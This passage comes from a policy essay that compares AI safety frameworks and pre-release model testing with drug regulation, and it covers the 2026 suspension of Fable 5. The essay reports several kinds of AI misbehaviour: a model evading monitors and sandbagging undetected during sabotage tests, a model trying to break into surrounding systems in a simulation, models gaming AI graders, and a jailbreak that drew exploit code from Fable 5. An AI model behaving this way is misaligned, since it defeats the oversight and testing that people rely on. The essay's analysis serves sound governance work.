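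The published standard also has no numbers, so it is hard to judge the test results against it. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI has further filters to catch requests the model doesn't refuse. In a simulation based on the July attack, the predecessor tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company would have held Astra back if its refusal rate had been 85% or 75%.

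*Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), published with the release, describes a weakness in one of the protections. Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. It could also perform below its ability in tests without being detected. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions. But the standard called for rapid detection, and OpenAI did not publish how often a monitor may fail.

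*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that "sufficiently minimize" means almost nothing, because the phrase could describe adequate safeguards at any level of danger. With Astra, the vague wording made it easier for OpenAI to say it had complied, whether or not its judgment was right. OpenAI did limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

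The evidence for the rating itself is stronger. Astra got a perfect score on one public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, although OpenAI was concerned that the model had already been exposed to the material. In sessions led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, which is a stricter criterion than one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI appears to have interpreted it cautiously.

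On 7 August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. When it announced the rating on 1 September, it gave no results from those groups, so outsiders had only OpenAI's account of the evidence.

OpenAI's framework also has no pass mark for the two kinds of behaviour that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe new alignment tests, in place by then, that could block an Astra model from wider use inside the company. Staff may therefore have set a pass mark before they saw the results, but OpenAI's description of the tests doesn't include one.

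### What developers disclose when they revise

OpenAI left its framework unchanged while it worked out what the Critical level required. More often, developers change the text, and readers have to find out what changed. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from the seven that had revised theirs. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the changes. Zhu checked whether someone reading only that account would learn of each material change, such as a change to a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences.

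The accounts did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64% (confidence interval 59% to 69%). The figure falls to 118, or 30%, if a change counts as identified when the developer mentioned its general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Microsoft, for example, changed the review of its framework from every six months to every twelve and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

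| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not identified at all | Share of altered commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |

DeepMind changed its research threshold in version 3.0, saying in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it could speed up AI development, or already had, so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the figure and the dates. It also shortened "can or has been used" to "has been used", so the level now seems to depend on an acceleration that has already happened.

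Other numerical thresholds have disappeared too. In December 2025, xAI's policy was to release a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, a low bar but one that anyone could check. By June 2026, the company had replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk, without publishing an account of the change. Meta weakened a more important rule but disclosed this plainly in its list of changes. Its framework used to forbid the release of models in its high-risk category and now allows it with sufficient safeguards.

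Of the 306 existing commitments that developers materially changed or removed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to about 48%. This recalculation from Zhu's counts gives a minor new commitment the same weight as the loss of a major one.

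Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened their rules and 52% of those that strengthened them. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%, so there is only weak evidence that developers specifically hide the changes that weaken their rules, and Zhu does not accuse them of it. Changing rules without fully identifying the changes resembles outcome switching in drug trials, except that developers change the rules instead of the reported result.

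The study's main limitation is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the independent checks, while Zhu wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a change had been fully or only partly announced. On a shared sample, coding by two other models gave strict figures of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The true share could therefore lie somewhat outside the published interval. But Zhu released the passages behind each decision, so anyone can check the examples.

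### California's law and the EU code

Two sets of rules now cover how developers revise their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess their framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

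Neither text sets the capability thresholds. SB 53 allows California to fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework, which could make the developer's promises legally binding. However, companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework about 13 months after the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A company that breaks a promise, such as the one to halt development, may therefore not break the law unless its document for regulators repeats that promise.

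The disclosure rules have not visibly made revisions easier to follow. In the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect, developers failed to fully identify 60% of the changes, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to show that the law made matters worse. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

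Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced only one revision that had a marked-up copy. That copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its host site, so readers can't check the framework's list of changes against the old texts. A duty to list changes would therefore work better if developers also had to keep every old version public, as the US trial registry does. Even then, developers could weaken a threshold without anyone else's approval.

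## How well do AI tests predict real harm, and can they be gamed?

Even if nobody weakens a threshold, it is only as good as the tests behind it. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it will lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The developer can't measure that, so it measures something easier, such as how many questions about viruses the model answers correctly. The score is a surrogate endpoint, and someone has to check whether it predicts the harm it stands in for.

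Fully checking whether AI tests predict real harm would require letting people attempt attacks. Researchers can partly check by measuring whether novices do better with a model than without one at safe laboratory work that takes similar skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes uplift tests of this kind.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves five laboratory procedures in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The procedures modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, but none involved a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic,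 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials they needed.

The primary endpoint was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was probably the ambiguous laboratory trial that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause.

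The researchers followed most of the rules learned from drug trials. They registered the primary endpoint before the work began and wrote the analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know either. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, but they did so before seeing the results by group, and they disclosed the change.

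The trial's main problem was that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that make success more than two and a half times as likely. Nobody has set a limit for AI uplift, but the upper end of this interval would have exceeded the FDA's old limit of 1.8 for heart risk from diabetes drugs.

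The trial's other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A drug reviewer would give these results less weight than the primary endpoint, but all three favor the AI group.

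The trial had no positive control, so it is unclear how many novices could have finished in eight weeks even with an expert's help.

### The same generation of models on written tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their participants answered difficult biology questions or solved problems on a computer, and did no laboratory work. Overall, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

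| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Written questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Laboratory: keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On both sets of written questions in the table, novices with AI scored higher than experts who had the internet but no AI. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

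AI made novices' scores on the written questions four to five times as high, but even the most optimistic reading of the laboratory data puts the gain on the core tasks at only 2.6 times. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. A regulator who had used the written scores as a surrogate would have greatly overestimated how much these models helped novices finish laboratory work.

Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and this is probably part of the explanation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

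The two studies differ in other ways, though. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered all the written questions, switching between having AI and not having it. The laboratory participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biology-related fields. This is also a single comparison of one generation of models, whereas statisticians had 24 trials to test tumour shrinkage as a surrogate. Most earlier hands-on studies of AI in the laboratory had ten or fewer participants or were much shorter, so nobody yet knows how much a given rise in a written score raises success in the laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what a current one could do.

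Amazon tried a measure that falls between a written exam and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Amazon had set its criteria for a material improvement beforehand.

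By one measure, the model's instructions reached an expert's standard in several of the four areas, but the plans showed a confirmed material improvement in only one, the radiological. Amazon would have flagged more areas if it had judged the model by the quality of its instructions. A better plan is still a surrogate for real harm, because someone has to carry it out, and many novices in the laboratory trial failed at that stage.

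### Two models with nearly the same score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Epoch then gave them and four other models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap that had not shown up in the index.

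The previous month's results make the index look even worse. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round of the same exercise, at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model did no better on Epoch's work than GPT-6 Astra, despite its higher index score. The article also gives several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do on the job. For example, benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

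Hand grading doesn't settle which model is better, either, because the ranking depends on which work the testers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although it did badly at software engineering.

A combined index can hide differences between abilities, just as a combined endpoint in a drug trial can hide differences between outcomes. If a drug reduced heart attacks but increased strokes, the total might barely change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Capability thresholds concern particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, so a general index is a poor basis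 for deciding whether a model has crossed one.

### Leaked answers, easy tests and weak effort

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. A high score may then partly reflect memory, a problem called contamination. Because of this risk, OpenAI followed up Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the public test of exploiting known flaws, with a new version built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which it could not have memorised. The new test therefore supports the original conclusion about Astra's ability, although 20 items give only a rough measure. Even a perfect score on 20 independent items would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

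Drug researchers make a similar mistake when they notice that a drug seems to work in one subgroup and then cite the same patients as proof. The remedy is also similar, since a new trial needs new patients and a new test needs new questions. But a drug company can publish its whole trial plan without any risk that the drug will learn from it. An AI developer that publishes its questions in advance may spoil the test, which makes full pre-specification in public harder for AI than for medicine. (This is an inference from how contamination works.)

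People taking these tests can look up answers too. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

A test can also be too easy to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, because both get the top score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement for the model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It says the model reached the highest level that the games and ExploitBench could measure. Heart trials have a comparable problem when patients on placebo already do well.

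A low score on an easy test suggests that a model is below a capability threshold, provided that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If the model scores high, the developer can no longer use that test to rule the danger out, but the score doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold. This happened to Anthropic with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full ability, so the score is too low. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and some hardly used the models at all. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices often failed to get the right answer from a model that could give it, or got it and didn't trust it. A malicious user with more patience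 or skill might do much better.

The drug equivalent is a trial in which patients forget their tablets. Statisticians usually count everyone in their assigned group, and may also separately analyse those who followed the instructions. Hong and colleagues did both. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI kept cells alive, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But attendance is a poor measure of skilled use. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at that task, so asking participants to use AI more might not have changed the result.

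### Different set-ups, different scores

The same model can get quite different scores depending on what the testers allow it to do. OpenAI's published results on the fresh exploit test came from a version of Astra with special access for cybersecurity work, while ordinary users get a more restricted version. Both are worth testing, the unrestricted version to learn what a thief who stole the model could do and the restricted one to learn what a customer could do. People get confused only when someone quotes a score for one version as if it described the other.

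MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, makes a related complaint about the puzzle games. OpenAI tested Astra with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and in its launch chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio concedes that the software may fairly reflect how people use the product, but part of the apparent progress could come from the change in set-up. A drug company could similarly exaggerate its drug's advantage by comparing it at full strength with too low a dose of a competitor's.

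Uplift depends just as much on what the comparison group has. On one long virology problem in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI averaged 53% and those without it averaged 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the model's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. When the researchers tested models alone on this problem, they scored refusals as zero. That is reasonable for judging a product with its safeguards, but it can make a capable model look weak.

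Drug regulators would recognise all of these faults and can deal with most of them by insisting on a fair comparison, asking for another trial or re-analysing the data. Two other problems have no drug equivalent. A model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so a low score may understate what it can do. Models also often infer that they are probably being tested, and may then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use.

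A pill acts on the body the same way in a trial as it does at home. People do behave differently in trials, so patients and doctors usually aren't told who got the drug. Participants in an uplift study always know whether they have an AI model, because nobody has invented a convincing placebo for one. Even if they could be blinded, that would not help if the model behaved differently when tested.

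A positive control doesn't help much here either, because it could show that the participants were able to learn the task but not that the model had performed at its full ability. Testers need separate evidence of that. Until they have it, a reassuring result about a model's abilities deserves less trust than a similar result for a drug.

Models can also raise their scores by appealing to the grader. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if it isn't what the user wanted. Epoch found that models judging work preferred their own output to better work by people. Developers use AI graders because they are cheap and fast, but these results are a good reason to have people check at least a sample.

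### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which requires no test questions or graders. Models learn to predict the next piece of text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers can then give a model new text and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

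In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

A limit on perplexity is attractive because perplexity has kept falling as models improved, while many benchmarks have become useless now that models get nearly everything right (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The limit would also be a number, unlike most capability thresholds.

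Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply and his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a model's pretraining loss doesn't reflect what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

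The figures from Kaplan's reply support the first objection. They appear in 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the dispute. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

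An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. By the reasoning of Prentice's criterion, loss is a good surrogate for capability only if models with the same loss are equally capable, however developers trained them afterwards. GPT-4o and o3 had the same loss but plainly differed in capability. The capability score is also a surrogate, since it measures general ability and not the chance of harm.

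OpenAI's published perplexity curve shows the same weakness over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, except for GPT-4.5, the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might constrain developers more now than it would have in 2024.

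Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about half the speed of the best such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

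Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four of these difficulties that Pachocki had already named, including advances outside pretraining and the trouble of comparing companies. They also give a simple example of how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. An auditor would catch that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into pieces.

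A developer wants good scores on the benchmarks it advertises, but a capability limit gives it a reason to make its model look weak. It can do this through its choice of data or method, even if the model itself isn't deceptive. Drug companies face the same temptation in safety trials, but the FDA checks their data itself. Larsen and colleagues likewise think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

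They still favour a perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party enforces it, because a concrete number is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe. That seems right. A perplexity limit could slow one source of progress, and outsiders could check it more easily than most of the thresholds now in force. But a model that stays within the limit may still be dangerous, so developers would have to keep testing directly for dangerous abilities.

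## Is there an emergency route for AI models?

Drug law has written procedures for releasing a product people need before testing is finished, and for stopping one whose dangers appear only after it is on the market. The FDA can release a product early by granting an emergency use authorization. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must then offer the company a fast hearing. A secretary has used that power only once, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug before a suspension is needed.

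At the start of 2026 the United States had neither an approval procedure nor an emergency route for AI models. By July the government had forced one developer to withdraw two models and asked another to hold one back. Developers were also giving selected organisations early access to models they thought too dangerous for the public.

### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute found that it could run a 32-step attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for a person, with some reliability. Ball and Frazier (2026) cite this result in *Kicking the Tires* and ask whether the president could make developers submit such models for vetting. They consider three laws and think none gives him a secure basis for doing so. They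 propose a voluntary test two or three weeks before release, which developers might accept because none would want to be blamed for an attack after skipping the test.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

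One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for AI models. The system covers only cyber abilities, so it would not include a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald.

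At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

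Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was not among the laws that Ball and Frazier had considered five weeks earlier. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the Commerce Department had never used this power over emerging technologies. The department regularly sends companies private letters restricting sales to particular customers, often of chips to China, but a letter this broad was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

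An administration official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got past its safeguards (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic identified the company as Amazon and the model as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5.

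The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate. The administration approved a wider launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

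### What made the models safe again?

Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's filters also stop the request, a user may get much the same answer from it. If the answers were harmless all along, as Anthropic maintains, that would matter little, but then the new filter is a strange reason to lift the ban. Anthropic also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

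The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thought the government's handling of Fable 5 was in some ways worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that Congress wrote, and companies can contest its decisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, pointed out that the voluntary framework was still unpublished in October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or even who had been allowed to read it.

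When the FDA revoked the emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine, it published a memorandum with the trial results and its own reanalysis of the laboratory studies. Lutnick, by contrast, explained Fable 5's return in a post on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

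The government had a case for acting. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Officials who hear three days after launch that someone has bypassed the safeguards can't know immediately how serious the problem is. If they wait for a full investigation and the jailbreak proves serious, attackers will have had weeks to use it. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticised the administration, accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

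That is a good argument for a short stop on incomplete evidence, but a weaker one for secrecy. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had conducted no review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). The government could reasonably keep its test questions secret, since publishing them might spoil the tests or help attackers. It could still tell developers which models it will review by pairing classified tests with a public screen based on computing power or ability, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests.

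Export controls were also an awkward tool because they restrict who may use a model rather than what it can do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign safety researchers lost access.

A public standard would have helped the government too. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some people suspected that the June letter was retaliation. The government could have answered that suspicion much more easily if it had published a standard beforehand and shown that Fable 5 did not meet it.

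### Early access for defenders

Anthropic offers restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. By early June about 200 firms had joined by invitation, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has a comparable programme for defenders called Daybreak. The idea is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. The head start may be short, because OpenAI had a model with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos by early May.

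An emergency use authorization has a similar purpose, but the rules are quite different.

| | Emergency use authorization | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency, with no adequate approved alternative | Anthropic judges a model too risky for the public but useful for defence |
| Evidence | The product "may be effective" and its benefits outweigh its risks | No legal standard |
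| Conditions | The FDA sets them, including warnings to patients and reports of side effects | Anthropic chooses the partners and sets the terms |
| Expiry | When the health secretary ends the declaration | No date fixed by law |
| Revocation | By the FDA, which must publish its reasons | By Anthropic, or by the Commerce Department, as in June 2026 |

The reason for restricting access also differs. The FDA uses an emergency authorization when it doesn't yet know whether a product works, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because it worked too well. Thalidomide may be a closer comparison, though this is an inference from the two cases. It causes severe birth defects but relieves a painful complication of leprosy, and the FDA approved it in 1998 on condition that only registered doctors, pharmacies and patients could handle it. The FDA approved those restrictions, while Anthropic wrote its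 own.

*Proposal*, an essay posted on an online forum, recommends that all the leading developers routinely give partners two or three months of early access to their models. Each partner would regularly publish a report on whether it thought the model was safe. The reports would be advisory at first, and over time readers could see which partners judged models well. Regulators might later require most of the partners to agree that a model is safe before its release.

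Public reports would be a real improvement, because it is hard to tell how much early access helps. The essay argues that Glasswing has already improved security. But the number of flaws that partners repair is only a surrogate for the number of attacks they prevent, and there was no comparable group of firms without the model to measure them against. Hydroxychloroquine's authorization had the same weakness.

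One reader of the essay objected that early access would concentrate power, because developers would pick well-connected organisations and smaller ones would have to defend themselves without the model. The reader added that some of the trusted partners might also break into other people's systems as part of their work. The author answered that a few months of early access gave little advantage, and that a few dozen organisations are easier to monitor than the entire public.

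Monitoring would still matter a lot. As an illustration, if each of 200 partners had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing the model, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%. If each had a one in 100 chance, it would be about 87%. Still, even one bad partner would probably do less harm than a release to everybody.

The June order offers some help to smaller organisations. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Ball and Frazier describe another option that needs no new law. If the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, finds that a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, a recovery fund can pay for help with finding flaws and protecting networks. The government could then help the people at risk, whatever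 it decided about the model.

In June the government temporarily did the opposite, with a letter that cut the Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5, although they could still use older models. Two weeks later Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" on a specific list use it again, saying there were now "appropriate safeguards" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the other partners. An order that exempted vetted defenders from the start would have avoided the interruption.

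Restricted release also doesn't limit the developer's own use of the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a model from the public unless the developer also delays its development and internal use. A company that withholds a model for four months can spend those months using it to build the next one. Under drug law, by contrast, a company can't treat its own staff with an unapproved drug outside a trial.

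### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence?

Several governments already require developers to report emergencies. California's SB 53 gives them 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China's written guidelines go further, defining four levels of severity and what to do before, during and after an incident. But its rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

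The government can learn from a report that something is wrong, but a report alone does not give it the power to act. Two American proposals would grant that power. They differ mostly in whether the government must go to court before or after it stops a model.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would require the government to go to court before suspending a model. Independent evaluators would assess each developer and its models, and report any catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model, according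 to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

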